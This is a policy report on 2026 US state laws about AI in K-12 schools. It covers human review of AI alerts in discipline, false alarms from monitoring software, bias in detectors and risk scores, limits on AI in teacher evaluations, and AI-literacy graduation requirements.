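*Structural Signals* (2026), a review by the education nonprofit Bellwether of K-12 bills that passed at least one chamber, describes such limits as a new pattern. Most of the AI bills it covers concern how schools should use AI, but a few specify decisions that schools should not leave to AI. Idaho's rule against replacing teachers and Nevada's 2025 ban on AI counselors apply the same principle.

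### How much weight AI may carry

Oklahoma's governor approved SB 1734 on May 12, according to BillSponsor's *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1734*. The Oklahoma Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1734* (2026) bars AI tools from being the primary basis for grading, discipline, placement, promotion, making a student repeat a grade, or other high-stakes decisions. An educator or authorized employee must also review AI output before anyone uses it in instruction, feedback, assessment or decision-making. School employees stay responsible for decisions that AI informs, and a district cannot pass that responsibility to a vendor.

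The law does not define "primary basis." If an AI score counts for 40% of a grade and the teacher's own mark for 60%, the AI score is clearly not the primary basis. But if the AI score counts for 40% and three other assignments count for 20% each, the AI score is the largest single factor, and a parent could argue that the district has broken the law. The State Board of Education may write rules that settle such questions. SB 1734 itself sets no penalty for a district that misapplies the term.

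The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026) covered discipline but not grades. It barred schools from using software as the "sole" or "determinative" basis for a punishment. A ban covering only the "sole" basis would be weak, because a school could get around it by adding any second reason. "Determinative" was meant to cover cases where other reasons exist but the software's output decides the outcome. The bill went further for the most serious steps. A school could not suspend, expel or remove a student, or refer one to the police, based solely on an automated score. It also could not do so based solely on surveillance data "without independent human investigation and consideration of context."

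The Washington Senate passed SB 5956 by a vote of 35 to 13 on February 10, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SSB 5956* (2026). The Washington State House of Representatives' *House Bill Report SSB 5956* (2026) records that the House Education Committee approved an amended version two weeks later, but the full House did not pass it. LegiList's *SB 5956* shows that the bill returned to the Senate Rules Committee on March 12 and lists no later action. Supporters will have to file it again in 2027.

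FutureEd reports that West Virginia's HB 5205 would have barred AI from making high-stakes decisions "independently," and that South Carolina's H 5253 would have required "meaningful human oversight" of them. Both terms are about as open to interpretation as Oklahoma's wording.

### A flagged message and a possible suspension

In a hypothetical case, Caleb, a ninth grader, writes to a friend on a school chat that he will kill Mr. Hale if there is another quiz. Monitoring software labels the message a threat of violence and alerts the principal, who considers a five-day suspension.

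Oklahoma's SB 1734 requires the principal to review the alert before acting on it and to make the decision personally, but not to read the rest of the conversation or speak to Caleb. The software may not meet the law's definition of a "classroom AI tool," but the rule on high-stakes decisions covers AI tools in general, though a program that only looks for words on a list might not count as AI. The principal could argue that the primary basis for the suspension is the message, which Caleb wrote, and that the software merely found it. This argument is hard to answer, and it would exempt many monitoring alerts from the primary-basis test. The test applies more clearly when the only evidence is the software's assessment, such as a score rating Caleb as likely to become violent.

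Washington's bill would have required more. It counted messages recorded by monitoring software as surveillance data, so the principal would have had to investigate and consider the context. That would probably mean reading the messages before and after the flagged one, hearing from Caleb and the friend, and asking whether Caleb had a history of conflict with Mr. Hale. If the friend replied with a joke and the two went on to talk about lunch, a suspension would be hard to defend. The principal could have shared information from the software with the police only if the law required it or if serious physical harm at school was imminent.

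Some of this is already law. Since *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court has required public schools to tell a student the accusation and hear the student's side before a short suspension, or soon afterward if the student is dangerous. The Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis SSB 5956* (2026) notes that Washington also forbids schools to suspend or expel a student solely because of a formal threat assessment. The bill would mainly have added an explicit duty to consider context and extended it to police referrals.

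In either state the review could become a formality. People tend to defer to automated advice, especially when they are busy, which researchers call automation bias. A principal who sees the software's label "threat" before reading a message might read one line, agree with the label and click a button to confirm it. That would arguably satisfy Oklahoma's review rule.

An amendment from a Washington House committee defined an independent human investigation as a "good faith review" by an authorized school employee or contractor. Allowing contractors could have weakened the rule, because a district might have tried to count the monitoring company's own reviewers as independent investigators. Gaggle, one of the largest such companies, says that trained staff screen flagged material before reporting it to schools. Students suing the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that outside contractors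 do this screening, according to the AI Incident Database.

Oklahoma's law does not require a principal to write down the reasons for a decision or a district to record how often its staff overrule the software. Both would take little work. Written reasons would give Caleb's parents something specific to challenge. A record of overruled alerts would help show whether staff were actually reviewing them, because reviewers who almost never disagree with software that is often wrong are probably not checking it.

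### False alarms in student monitoring

The best recent figures on how often monitoring software is wrong come from the Lawrence school district, whose data the Associated Press obtained through a public records request (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). The monitoring software, Gaggle, alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle also flagged an art class's photographs as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts.

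School officials in one district made these judgments themselves, and the district later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alarms. The figures also don't include real threats that the software missed. Officials in Lawrence say it detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, many parents would accept a large number of false alarms, as long as each one led to nothing worse than a conversation.

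Some schools see that conversation as a benefit in itself. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one year, about a tenth of the district's enrollment, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a copy of an investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times. A counselor there said alerts were a chance to meet students the counselor might not otherwise know. But if staff in Lawrence had spent half an hour on each alert, they would have needed about 600 hours in ten months.

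False alarms do the most harm when the police respond before anyone considers the context. In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged her joke about killing Mexicans. She had made it in a school chat where friends were teasing her about her tan. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive told the AP that the school had not used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A state that adopted Washington's test would have to decide whether a principal may investigate before making such a report.

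Prompt human review of an AI alert is not always enough. In October 2025, a system that scans camera footage for weapons mistook a bag of chips for a gun while four teenagers waited for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). School staff canceled the alert within two minutes, but police still came and searched the teenagers at gunpoint (Direct Message News, 2026, *AI mistook a Doritos bag for a gun*). Four current and former students sued on November 17, alleging in their complaint that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

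Even a very accurate gun detector can produce mostly false alarms, because school cameras record thousands of phones, bags and bottles for every gun. The system's 90% confidence score therefore does not mean that nine out of ten such alerts are correct. The person who checked the alert at Kenwood correctly judged it false, but the cancellation did not stop the police response. A law on human review would also have to ensure that everyone who received the alert learns of the reviewer's decision and acts on it.

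Washington legislators debated this kind of system. Citizen Portal's *House committee advances bill restricting school use of AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting, reports that Representative Keaton proposed an exception for weapons detection in narrow circumstances, such as a specific threat, and cited two incidents in other states. The committee rejected the exception. Keaton was right that speed matters when a student may be holding a gun, but a trained person can check a camera image in seconds, and the Kenwood staff did so in two minutes.

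Few districts have figures like those from Lawrence. A 2025 study described in UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* examined the public websites of 14 monitoring companies. It found that 71% of the companies used AI to flag activity, but only 43% reported having teams of people to review it. Most published little or nothing about error rates. Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software, repeats the two percentages and concedes that false alarms slow the response to students who need help. It also concludes that most tools produce alerts faster than schools can review them, which may be true but doesn't follow from the share of companies with review teams.

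### Bias in risk scores

Some monitoring products give each student a score as well as flagging messages. In the UC San Diego study, four of the 14 companies generated "risk scores" from students' online behavior. Senator T'wina Nobles, who sponsored Washington's bill, originally wanted to prohibit schools from using such systems in decisions about discipline and safety, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Nobles bill to protect students from harmful uses of AI* (2026).

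The version the Senate passed was milder. It banned scores that purport to measure a student's likelihood of misconduct, crime or violence, but only if an automated system was the sole or determinative basis for producing them. It also let schools analyze students' behavior to set a "level of concern" and offer support. The same software could produce the score and the level of concern from the same data, so they would differ mainly in how the school used them. A student with a high level of concern might get a counselor, but a principal might later give that student less benefit of the doubt.

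Little published evidence shows how accurate or fair these scores are, partly because companies disclose so little. In an older case, Wisconsin used a statistical model for years to predict a different outcome, whether students would graduate on time. The news outlet The Markup reported in 2023 that the model's warnings were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. A discipline score could also produce more false alarms for Black students, because its makers would probably train it on past punishments, and schools have long disciplined Black students more often. A wrongful suspension would be more harmful than a false alarm in Wisconsin, where the model was supposed to direct help to students.

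Newer studies have found bias in other school tools. The opinion article *Our children need a lot more protection from AI* (Knox, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI assistants for teachers recommended harsher approaches for struggling students whose names suggested they were Black. It also cites a study in which an AI grader gave Black students' essays lower scores than Asian students' essays, as human graders had.

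These findings point to a weakness in laws that rely on human review. A teacher who checks one AI-written behavior plan may find it reasonable, because the bias is visible only when someone compares many plans. A reviewer may also share the bias. Knox proposes that districts test each product before buying it by submitting nearly identical student work under different names. These tests would catch some problems that a principal reviewing Caleb's case could not. They would complement that review, since a tool that passes can still be wrong about Caleb.

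### AI-writing detectors and Arizona's HB 4040

An accusation of cheating is harder to check than an alert about a threat. AI-writing detectors look for statistical signs of machine writing, such as very predictable wording. A reviewer usually can't determine who wrote a flagged essay by reading it.

The best-known evidence of mistakes by AI detectors is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Writers with a limited vocabulary tend to use common words, which made their essays look machine-written.

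Some detectors have become much better. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and a free one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and their AI-written counterparts. The best commercial product wrongly flagged almost none of the longer human passages, while the free one did poorly. This suggests that schools should not treat all detectors alike. But the passages included product reviews, news articles and extracts from novels, so the results may not hold for a 12-year-old's homework.

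Even a low error rate can lead to many false accusations in a large district. If students there hand in 150,000 honest assignments a year and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the district will have 1,500 cases to sort out.

Arizona's *HB 4040* (2026) would require every school district, charter school and state university to adopt measures against unauthorized use of AI by July 2027. Its findings state that no detection system is perfect. If a district chose a detection system, a person would have to review each flagged assignment, and the student would have a right to appeal. The district would also need to reduce bias, protect privacy and set a maximum percentage of a submission that AI may generate. Enforcing that maximum would require a detector that can measure the percentage reliably, which is harder than telling a fully human essay from a fully AI-written one.

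The district could instead redesign its assignments and use no detector. The bill's examples include in-class tests, oral presentations, assignments based on personal experience, and real-time group work. Personal assignments are probably the least effective against cheating, since a chatbot can invent a plausible childhood memory. In-class tests are much harder to cheat on, but they take up lesson time and can't replace every long essay.

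HB 4040 does not specify what the reviewer must look at in districts that choose detection. A useful review would include earlier drafts, the document's editing history and a conversation in which the student explains the essay. A reviewer who only rereads the essay has little more information than the software used. Oklahoma's primary basis test would also apply to a detector's score, so a teacher there could not fail a student mainly because of the score.

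HB 4040 was introduced on February 5, and LegiList's *HB 4040* lists no later action.

### Illinois and California protect teachers

Illinois limits the use of AI in teacher evaluations under SB 2909, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 10, according to the law firm Franczek's *New Artificial Intelligence Developments for Illinois Schools*. The resulting law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0565*, bars evaluators from using AI to assign a numerical score or a rating such as "excellent" or "unsatisfactory" to any part of a teacher's evaluation. Evaluators may still use AI for administrative tasks, but they must tell the teacher which tool they used and what they used it for. Poor ratings can lead to a formal remediation plan and eventually to dismissal.

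The sponsor's office describes a broader ban than the law's text clearly contains. Illinois Senate Democrats' *SB 2909* presents the law as preventing administrators from using AI to write evaluations. The text bars AI from assigning scores and ratings, but it is less clear whether a principal may ask a chatbot to turn observation notes into paragraphs. A chatbot's draft that describes a lesson as disorganized comes close to rating it. Each district's joint committee on evaluation will decide how evaluators and teachers may use AI, and it should settle this question early.

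Teachers, in turn, may not use AI to generate evidence of their professional practice for an evaluator. This could affect many of them, since teachers often use AI for planning and administration. A lesson plan drafted with AI may count as prohibited evidence if an evaluator asks to see it, even though the teacher was free to use it in class.

California's AB 2148 began as a much broader bill. In April, the California Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) analyzed a version that would have let school and college employees refuse to use any educational technology and stopped employers from disciplining them based on AI output. Schools could have used only technology that staff could easily switch off. The California Federation of Teachers supported the bill and pointed to two private Alpha Schools in California where it said software had replaced every teacher. The Small Schools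 Association objected that districts could no longer require staff to use the systems that record grades and attendance. The committee's analysts added that the right to switch off technology might extend to security cameras and alert systems.

Legislators cut nearly all of AB 2148 before Governor Newsom signed it on June 30. The law defines a public school employee, and a contractor performing services in a public school, as a natural person. GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026) reproduces the final text, which contains no rule on lessons, grading or the use of AI tools. The title of Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) therefore overstates what the law does. The law would stop a district from listing a chatbot as a teacher. It probably would not stop the district from having students learn from software all day while one adult supervised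 the room, although other state rules on teachers' credentials and class sizes might. It is also unclear how the law treats companies that schools hire, such as tutoring firms, because it defines a contractor as a natural person.

### Quick feedback and the duty to review

Bellwether supports firm limits on AI in teacher evaluation, discipline and promotion but worries about rules as broad as Oklahoma's. If a teacher has to review every AI comment on a practice exercise before the student sees it, the student loses the quick feedback that makes the software useful. In a class of 30 where each student receives five comments, a teacher who spends 20 seconds on each comment would need 50 minutes, about the length of the lesson. A tutoring chatbot could hardly operate under such a rule because it has to answer at once.

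There is a good case for some teacher review of even low-stakes AI feedback. Students learning a subject often can't tell when an explanation is wrong, and if no teacher sees it, nobody will correct it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, California's 2025 guidance lists AI feedback without educator review among the practices that could undermine the quality of education. It is also uncertain how much students would lose if teacher review were required, since the Stanford review found little strong evidence on AI in schools.

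This reply justifies checking a tool before students use it and reading a sample of its comments afterward, but not reading every comment in advance. Bellwether therefore has the stronger argument about Oklahoma's rule. The requirement also seems to conflict with the rest of the law, which defines and regulates "student-facing" tools that give students feedback. This suggests that legislators expected schools to use them. The State Board of Education could write a rule that treats general supervision of a tool as review. But the law's text requires review of outputs "prior to use," so it would be safer for the legislature to amend it. Until then, cautious districts might drop their AI tutors while others keep using them.

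### Whether a law should mention AI

Bellwether also argues that legislators should name the decision they want to protect rather than the technology, because a law about "AI tools" will become harder to apply as AI becomes part of ordinary software. Bellwether cites Washington's bill as a model because it protected discipline decisions and defined an automated decision system by what it does. The definition covered any computational process that "makes or materially influences decisions or recommendations concerning a student," whether or not anyone would call it AI.

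A definition this broad could cover a spreadsheet that counts absences and tells the principal which students have missed ten days. In the House committee, Representative Couture complained that "materially influences" was undefined and could lead to lawsuits, according to Citizen Portal. The early version of California's AB 2148 narrowed its definition by expressly excluding calculators, databases and spam filters. Such a list helps, but legislators have to update it as software changes, which Bellwether wanted to avoid.

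The contrast between the bills is also smaller than Bellwether suggests. Oklahoma and Illinois name both AI and the protected decisions, and Washington's bill had separate rules for surveillance technology and facial recognition. For suspensions, a legislature could leave technology out entirely and require an employee to investigate and write down the reasons. The rule would apply equally whether the information came from an AI alert, a spreadsheet or a rumor. It would not stop a district from keeping a list of students whom software has rated as dangerous, since a list is not yet a decision. Legislators who object to the list itself would still have to describe the software that produces it.

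## AI lessons and graduation requirements

People can catch a chatbot's mistakes only if they can recognize a wrong answer, and a student using a chatbot at home is usually the only person checking. In 2026 several states passed laws on what schools should teach about AI. A legislature can require a course for graduation, order the state board of education to add AI to its academic standards, put AI into a separate technology course, or let schools offer an elective.

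| Bill | What it calls for | Students | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama HB 329 | A course with computer science, including AI, to graduate | Class of 2032 onward | Enacted |
| Georgia SB 179 | A course with computer science, including AI, to graduate | Class of 2037 onward | Enacted |
| Mississippi SB 2294 | A course with computer science, including AI, to graduate | Ninth graders from 2029–30 | Enacted |
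| Utah HB 218 | AI literacy in a digital skills course | Grade 7 or 8, from 2027–28 | Enacted |
| Utah HB 273 | AI in the computer science standards, plus an optional course | All grades; optional course in high school | Enacted |
| North Carolina HB 301 | AI literacy in the computer science standards | All grades, by 2028–29 | AI provisions enacted in the state budget |
| New Jersey A 4352 and S 2862 | AI lessons within computer science | Kindergarten to grade 12 | In committee |
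| Hawaii SB 2212 | A six-week AI literacy course to graduate | Grades 11 and 12, from 2027–28 | Failed |

### Alabama's course requirement

Alabama's *HB329* (2026) requires students, starting with the class of 2032 (seventh graders in fall 2026), to earn at least one credit, normally a year's work, in an approved computer science course, or to complete an approved course in another subject with computer science built in. The law adds AI to the state's definition of computer science, and approved courses must cover the concepts in that definition. But it does not set how much time courses must spend on AI.

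The education department still has to approve courses and set minimum standards for those that combine computer science with another subject. In *Guidance Regarding Implementation of Act #2026-507 Computer Science Provisions*, state superintendent Mackey (2026) told districts at the end of July that details would follow. The law may also change less than it seems to, because Code.org already counted Alabama among 12 states with a computer science requirement before legislators took up HB 329 (Education Week, 2025).

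### Utah's middle school course and new standards

HB 218, the Utah Legislature's *Digital Skills Amendments* (2026), updates the state's existing required middle school course on digital skills. The state board must have new standards ready for 2027–28. AI literacy is one of 16 topics, along with cyberbullying, screen time and copyright. Under the law, it includes what AI can and cannot do, its ethics and its effects on society. The law sets no number of hours. If the course runs for a semester of about 90 lessons and teachers divide the time equally among the topics, AI literacy would get fewer than six lessons. Lessons on algorithms and on judging online information would overlap with it.

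The Utah Legislature's *Digital Literacy Amendments* (2026), the first version of Representative Jordan Teuscher's HB 218, would have required high school students to take a half-credit course with a final assessment to graduate. The enacted version reaches students earlier, at about the age when most get their first smartphone, according to KSL's *Utah's 'tip of the spear' strategy*. But legislators dropped the assessment, which could have shown what students had learned.

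Utah's HB 273, *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026), adds AI to the state's computer science standards, under which students are to learn about AI and how to use it appropriately as a tool. The sponsor, Representative Ariel Defay, told KSL that a kindergarten lesson might be "AI is a computer; it's not a person," while older students would learn what an algorithm is. The law limits classroom screen time in the early grades but exempts lessons that teach these standards.

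HB 273 also allows high schools to offer an elective AI sandbox course, in which students experiment with AI under supervision in a secure system. The sandbox in Utah's SB 322, by contrast, was a plan for testing companies' products.

### Georgia, Mississippi, North Carolina and New Jersey

Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, signed SB 179 on May 12, according to PRIA's *Georgia SB 179*, a page on a bill-tracking site. CBS News' *Gov. Kemp vetos 12 Georgia bills before signing deadline* (2026) does not list it among the vetoes. The requirement begins in 2031–32, but the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 179* (2026) applies it only to students graduating in 2037 or later. The class of 2037 was in second grade in the fall of 2026. Students can take the course in any grade from eighth to twelfth.

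Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, approved SB 2294 on April 8, according to PRIA's *Mississippi SB 2294*. The computer science requirement began as a separate bill, the Mississippi Future Innovators Act, which died in committee. Negotiators from the two chambers then added the requirement to SB 2294, a large package on reading, math, civics and personal finance, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *New Mississippi Law Aims to Improve Reading, Math, Financial Literacy, Computer Science* (2026). Both chambers approved the package unanimously, but this is weak evidence of support for AI lessons in particular, because a legislator who opposed them would have had to vote against the reading program too.

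North Carolina also used a larger bill. In June its Senate voted unanimously for HB 301, which covered AI in schools and children's use of social media (Taylor and Denning, *Putting guardrails on AI in education. Bipartisan support for NC legislation*, 2026). Legislators put the bill's AI standards into the state budget. The *2026 Appropriations Act* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026) requires the State Board of Education to add AI literacy to the computer science standards, put the new standards into use by 2028–29 and update the AI part every two years. A 2023 law already requires students to pass a computer science course to graduate, so the new material should reach all of them without another graduation requirement.

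The North Carolina budget also requires districts and charter schools to have an AI policy by June 2027. Unusually, it requires the state education department to evaluate generative AI tools and publish a list of those it has reviewed. This would give small districts much of the help with vetting software that small districts in other states lack.

New Jersey's S 2862 and A 4352 have made little progress. The bills would have districts teach AI from kindergarten through grade 12 as part of the state's computer science standards, according to BillTrack50's *NJ S2862* (2026). LegiList's *A 4352* (2026) shows no action on A 4352 since it went to committee on February 19. An earlier version died on January 12, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A4936* (2024), and S 2862 appeared the next day. Both current bills can carry over into 2027.

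### What one student would give up

Maya, a hypothetical student, starts ninth grade in Alabama in 2028 and wants the general education diploma, which takes 24 credits, including four in math and four in science. HB 329 does not allow the total to rise, so computer science has to replace something. Her local superintendent decides whether it can count as math, science, career and technical education, or an elective.

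| Subject | Without computer science | Counted as math | Counted as an elective |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Math | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Science | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social studies | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Computer science | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 24 |

If the course counts as math, Maya can skip a fourth year of math, perhaps statistics or precalculus. That would be a poor choice if she hopes to study engineering. Each public university also decides whether to accept computer science as math for admission. If the course counts as an elective, she might give up a year of band or Spanish. She could also choose a career course that includes computer science. If she had already planned to take that course, she would give up nothing, but she might learn very little about AI.

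Georgia and Mississippi both list courses that computer science cannot replace, including algebra, geometry and biology, but Georgia lets it replace a year of a modern language, Latin or fine arts. FutureEd found that most of the year's graduation bills left the total number of credits unchanged. Such bills are easier to pass because nobody has to lengthen the school day or vote openly to cut another subject.

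### Hawaii's six-week course

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence Literacy Education* (2026), SB 2212, would have displaced less existing coursework. It would have required juniors and seniors to pass an AI literacy course of at least six weeks, which the education department could have fitted into existing classes. The course would have covered machine learning, generative AI, ethics, good practice in school and at work, and AI's connection to Hawaii's history, environment and culture. Students would also have studied their own school's AI policy, which is a sensible idea because many teenagers do not know their school's rules.

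The bill included $5 million for a three-year program of grants to schools for teacher training and lesson materials. That is more than 12 times what North Carolina set aside for AI training, though North Carolina has roughly ten times as many public school students. But only certified AI literacy teachers could have taught the course, and a council of local AI industry representatives would have designed the certification. The bill reserved no seats on the council for teachers. Schools would have had about a year from the law's effective date to prepare.

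SB 2212 failed without getting past the committees that received it on January 26, according to Civil Beat's *S.B. No. 2212* (2026).

### Teachers, money and late start dates

Some schools cannot yet offer a computer science course. According to the North Carolina General Assembly, the state's budget lets districts and charter schools in Wake and Johnston counties waive the computer science graduation requirement for students who entered ninth grade in 2026 if no suitable course is available. Wake County includes Raleigh, the state capital, so the problem affects urban areas too. A school that uses the waiver must tell the state by January 2027 which course it will offer the next year.

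Computer science teachers have long been scarce. In 2016, American universities graduated 36 teachers prepared to teach the subject, and 41 states produced none, according to THE Journal's *Just 36 Teachers Across U.S. Graduated in 2016 Ready to Teach CS* (2018). The figure is old and leaves out teachers of math, business and other subjects who learned to teach computer science later. Still, retraining teachers in large numbers takes years.

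In 2024–25, 6.1% of students in 42 states took computer science, according to the California School Boards Association's *The importance of computer science education in the age of AI*. Education Week reports 10.4% for the states with a graduation requirement. If every student took one yearlong course during four years of high school, about 25% would be enrolled in any given year. Whiteboard Advisors' *Despite Progress, Gaps in Access to CS Education Persist* cites the same figure as a national projection. Even the states that already have a requirement would therefore need more than twice as many computer science places.

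Remote teaching could fill part of the gap. Georgia and Mississippi allow a teacher to work from another location if an adult supervises the students in person. Georgia also raised the maximum fee for its state virtual school from $250 to $350 per student for each semester course. Alabama allows virtual courses only when teaching in person isn't feasible.

Few of the laws fund teacher training. Utah's two bills appropriated nothing, though an AI specialist at the state board told KSL that Utah already trains 6,000 teachers a year to use AI. Georgia's training grants depend on future budgets. North Carolina gave a university institute $400,000 to produce ten hours of online lessons, which all teachers must complete by June 2028. That is less than $5 for each of the state's roughly 90,000 public school teachers, who will spend a total of about 900,000 hours on the lessons. Ten hours may be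 enough to learn how to use AI responsibly in class, but it would not prepare an English teacher to teach computer science.

Maryland's SB 720 includes paid teacher training. According to the Illinois General Assembly, the state's proposed HB 4411 would require students to take one year of computer science and AI, and would create an introductory teaching credential so that more licensed teachers could teach the classes.

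Late start dates give states time to train teachers, but they suit a fast-changing subject poorly. ChatGPT was less than four years old when Kemp signed Georgia's law, and the first students the law covers will graduate 11 years later. The state board sets the course content, so it can update the AI lessons before 2031. However, Georgia's law sets no schedule for updates, while North Carolina's requires one every two years. A more certain drawback of the delay is that Georgia students who were in third grade or above in the fall of 2026 can graduate without the course.

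### What AI lessons achieve

The evidence on AI literacy teaching is thin. Supporters of the requirements often cite a Brookings Institution report which found that students whose high schools offered computer science later earned 8% more, whatever career they chose (Axios, *CEOs push AI and computer science as a grad requirement*, 2025). That finding concerns access to computer science courses, not whether students can use AI well. Anyone whose salary researchers could measure by 2025 had probably left high school before ChatGPT existed or soon afterward.

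Research on judging websites is closer to what AI literacy courses are meant to teach. In a 2022 study, Sam Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford compared 271 high school students who received six lessons on checking online sources with 228 who did not. The lessons taught students to leave an unfamiliar site and look up what others say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging credibility. This suggests that a short course like Hawaii's could work. But a chatbot's answer often has no author or publisher to look up, so the same method may help less.

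The Alabama, Georgia, North Carolina and Utah laws do not require anyone to test what students learn about AI. Georgia will report how many teachers it trains, and North Carolina will report on how schools put the standards into practice. A state could therefore meet all its deadlines without knowing whether its students had become better at spotting a false answer.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, will include media and AI literacy in its 2029 international test of 15-year-olds, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). ACER, the Australian research organization in charge of the test, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. Students will work in simulated online environments with social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. They will have to evaluate content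 and make decisions, which is much closer to everyday use of AI than a written exam on how it works.

Piacentini and Vargas-Madriz explain in *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age* that the OECD combines media and AI literacy because misinformation, personalized feeds and generative AI now affect the same online information. The details may still change, since *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) contains only a first draft of the test's framework.

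Utah students who take the new course in eighth grade in 2027–28 will be about the right age for PISA 2029. Alabama's first class under HB 329 will be too, though many of its members won't have taken their course yet. Georgia's first class will still be in elementary school. PISA tests a national sample, so it can't show whether one state's law worked unless that state pays for a larger sample of its own. There will also be no earlier scores to compare with.

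### Programming and judging AI's answers

More than 200 chief executives signed a letter in May 2025 urging states to require AI and computer science for graduation, Axios reported. The letter, part of an effort led by Code.org, followed President Trump's order on AI education and based its argument largely on employers' needs. That argument has since weakened. Taylor and Denning report that unemployment among computer science graduates rose from 6.1% to 7% within months and reached 7.8% among computer engineering graduates.

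Other arguments for the laws are stronger. An optional course mainly attracts students who already like computers, while a requirement reaches everyone, and Whiteboard Advisors notes that more young women take computer science in states that require it. Most teenagers already use AI for schoolwork, whether or not anyone has taught them how. Lessons may also stay useful longer than rules about particular products. Teuscher told KSL that legislators "can't keep playing whack-a-mole with legislation for every new app."

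The main objection is that computer science courses may not teach what these students need. Alabama's law says that content should focus on "how to create new technologies, not simply how to use technology," and in high school this often means programming. If a student asks a chatbot about the causes of World War I and gets a fluent answer with an invented quotation, knowing some history and checking the source will help the student notice it, but knowing how to program will not.

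Code.org's president, Cameron Wilson, argues that "AI without CS is superficial" because it teaches students to use tools rather than understand them, K-12 Dive reports. Wilson has a point, since a student who knows that a language model produces likely text from patterns in its training data can see why a confident-sounding answer may be false. But a teacher can explain that in a few lessons, without a year of programming. Code.org also has a stake in the question because it produces computer science courses.

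The European Commission and the OECD define AI literacy more broadly. Their framework for schools has four areas, including engaging with AI and creating with it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU, OECD unveil AI literacy plan to redefine classrooms*. Utah's digital skills course is closer to this definition than Alabama's requirement is, and the News Literacy Project's *Utah’s digital skills course gets an update for the AI age* (2026) praises the course for teaching students to decide which information to trust. A Florida proposal, HB 1503, would have gone further by giving students practice in responsible AI use in both general education and computer science courses, FutureEd reports.

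This approach makes sense because judging an AI's answer depends heavily on knowing the subject. Matt Winters, the AI specialist at Utah's state board, told KSL, "If you have zero skill, a 10x multiplier is still zero." If he is right, a computer science requirement that replaces a year of statistics or Spanish could leave some students less able to catch AI's mistakes in those subjects.

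## How many of the bills became law

By early December 2026, about 16 of the year's state measures on AI in education had become law. FutureEd counted 11 enacted bills on June 10, and five more measures became law after that: Vermont's H 211, Illinois's SB 2909, California's AB 2148 and AB 1159, and the AI provisions in North Carolina's budget. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because FutureEd tracks only bills on classroom instruction and may have left out other laws from the spring. FutureEd names seven of its 11 bills. The other four may include the Mississippi and Georgia computer science laws, which the states' governors had signed by mid-May.

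It is harder to say what share of the bills passed, because the published lists range from about 60 bills to 134.

### Four lists of bills

Two groups besides MultiState and FutureEd surveyed the bills. The PIE Network, an association of state education advocacy groups, counted nearly 100 bills, according to ExcelinEd, and Bellwether reviewed roughly 60.

| List | Bills | As of | What it covers | Laws reported |
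|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 134 in 31 states | March | AI in schools and higher education, including student data | No total |
| PIE Network | Nearly 100 | May | Bills that could directly affect K-12 students' use of AI | No total |
| FutureEd | 71 in 27 states | June 10 | AI in classroom instruction | 11 |
| Bellwether | Roughly 60 | Summer | K-12 AI bills that passed at least one chamber | No total |

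Much of the difference comes from which bills each source includes. FutureEd leaves out bills on youth online safety and consumer protection, and it does not describe California's AB 1159, which is mainly a privacy law. Bellwether leaves out every bill that died in its first chamber, as many do.

Companion bills also raise the totals. FutureEd lists three Iowa bills (HSB 610, HF 2540 and SF 2094) that would all require the same semester of computer science and AI, so one proposal can count as three bills, though at most one of them needs to pass. In Maryland, SB 720 became law and its companion HB 1057 did not, so a tracker that counts both records one law and one failure. Virginia enacted both of its companion bills, so one policy can be counted as two laws.

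At least three of MultiState's 11 example proposals date from 2025. Addis filed California's AB 1159 that February, and Georgia's SB 179 first passed the state Senate that year. New York's A 9190 dates from November 3, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A09190* (2025). Adding a 2025 count to a 2026 count will count such bills twice.

Someone searching bill titles for "artificial intelligence" would also miss Georgia's SB 179. PRIA lists it under a title about sending transfer students' records to their new schools within five days. *K-12 Takeaways from Georgia's Legislative Session* (2026), a summary by the law firm Parker Poe, lists it under computer science.

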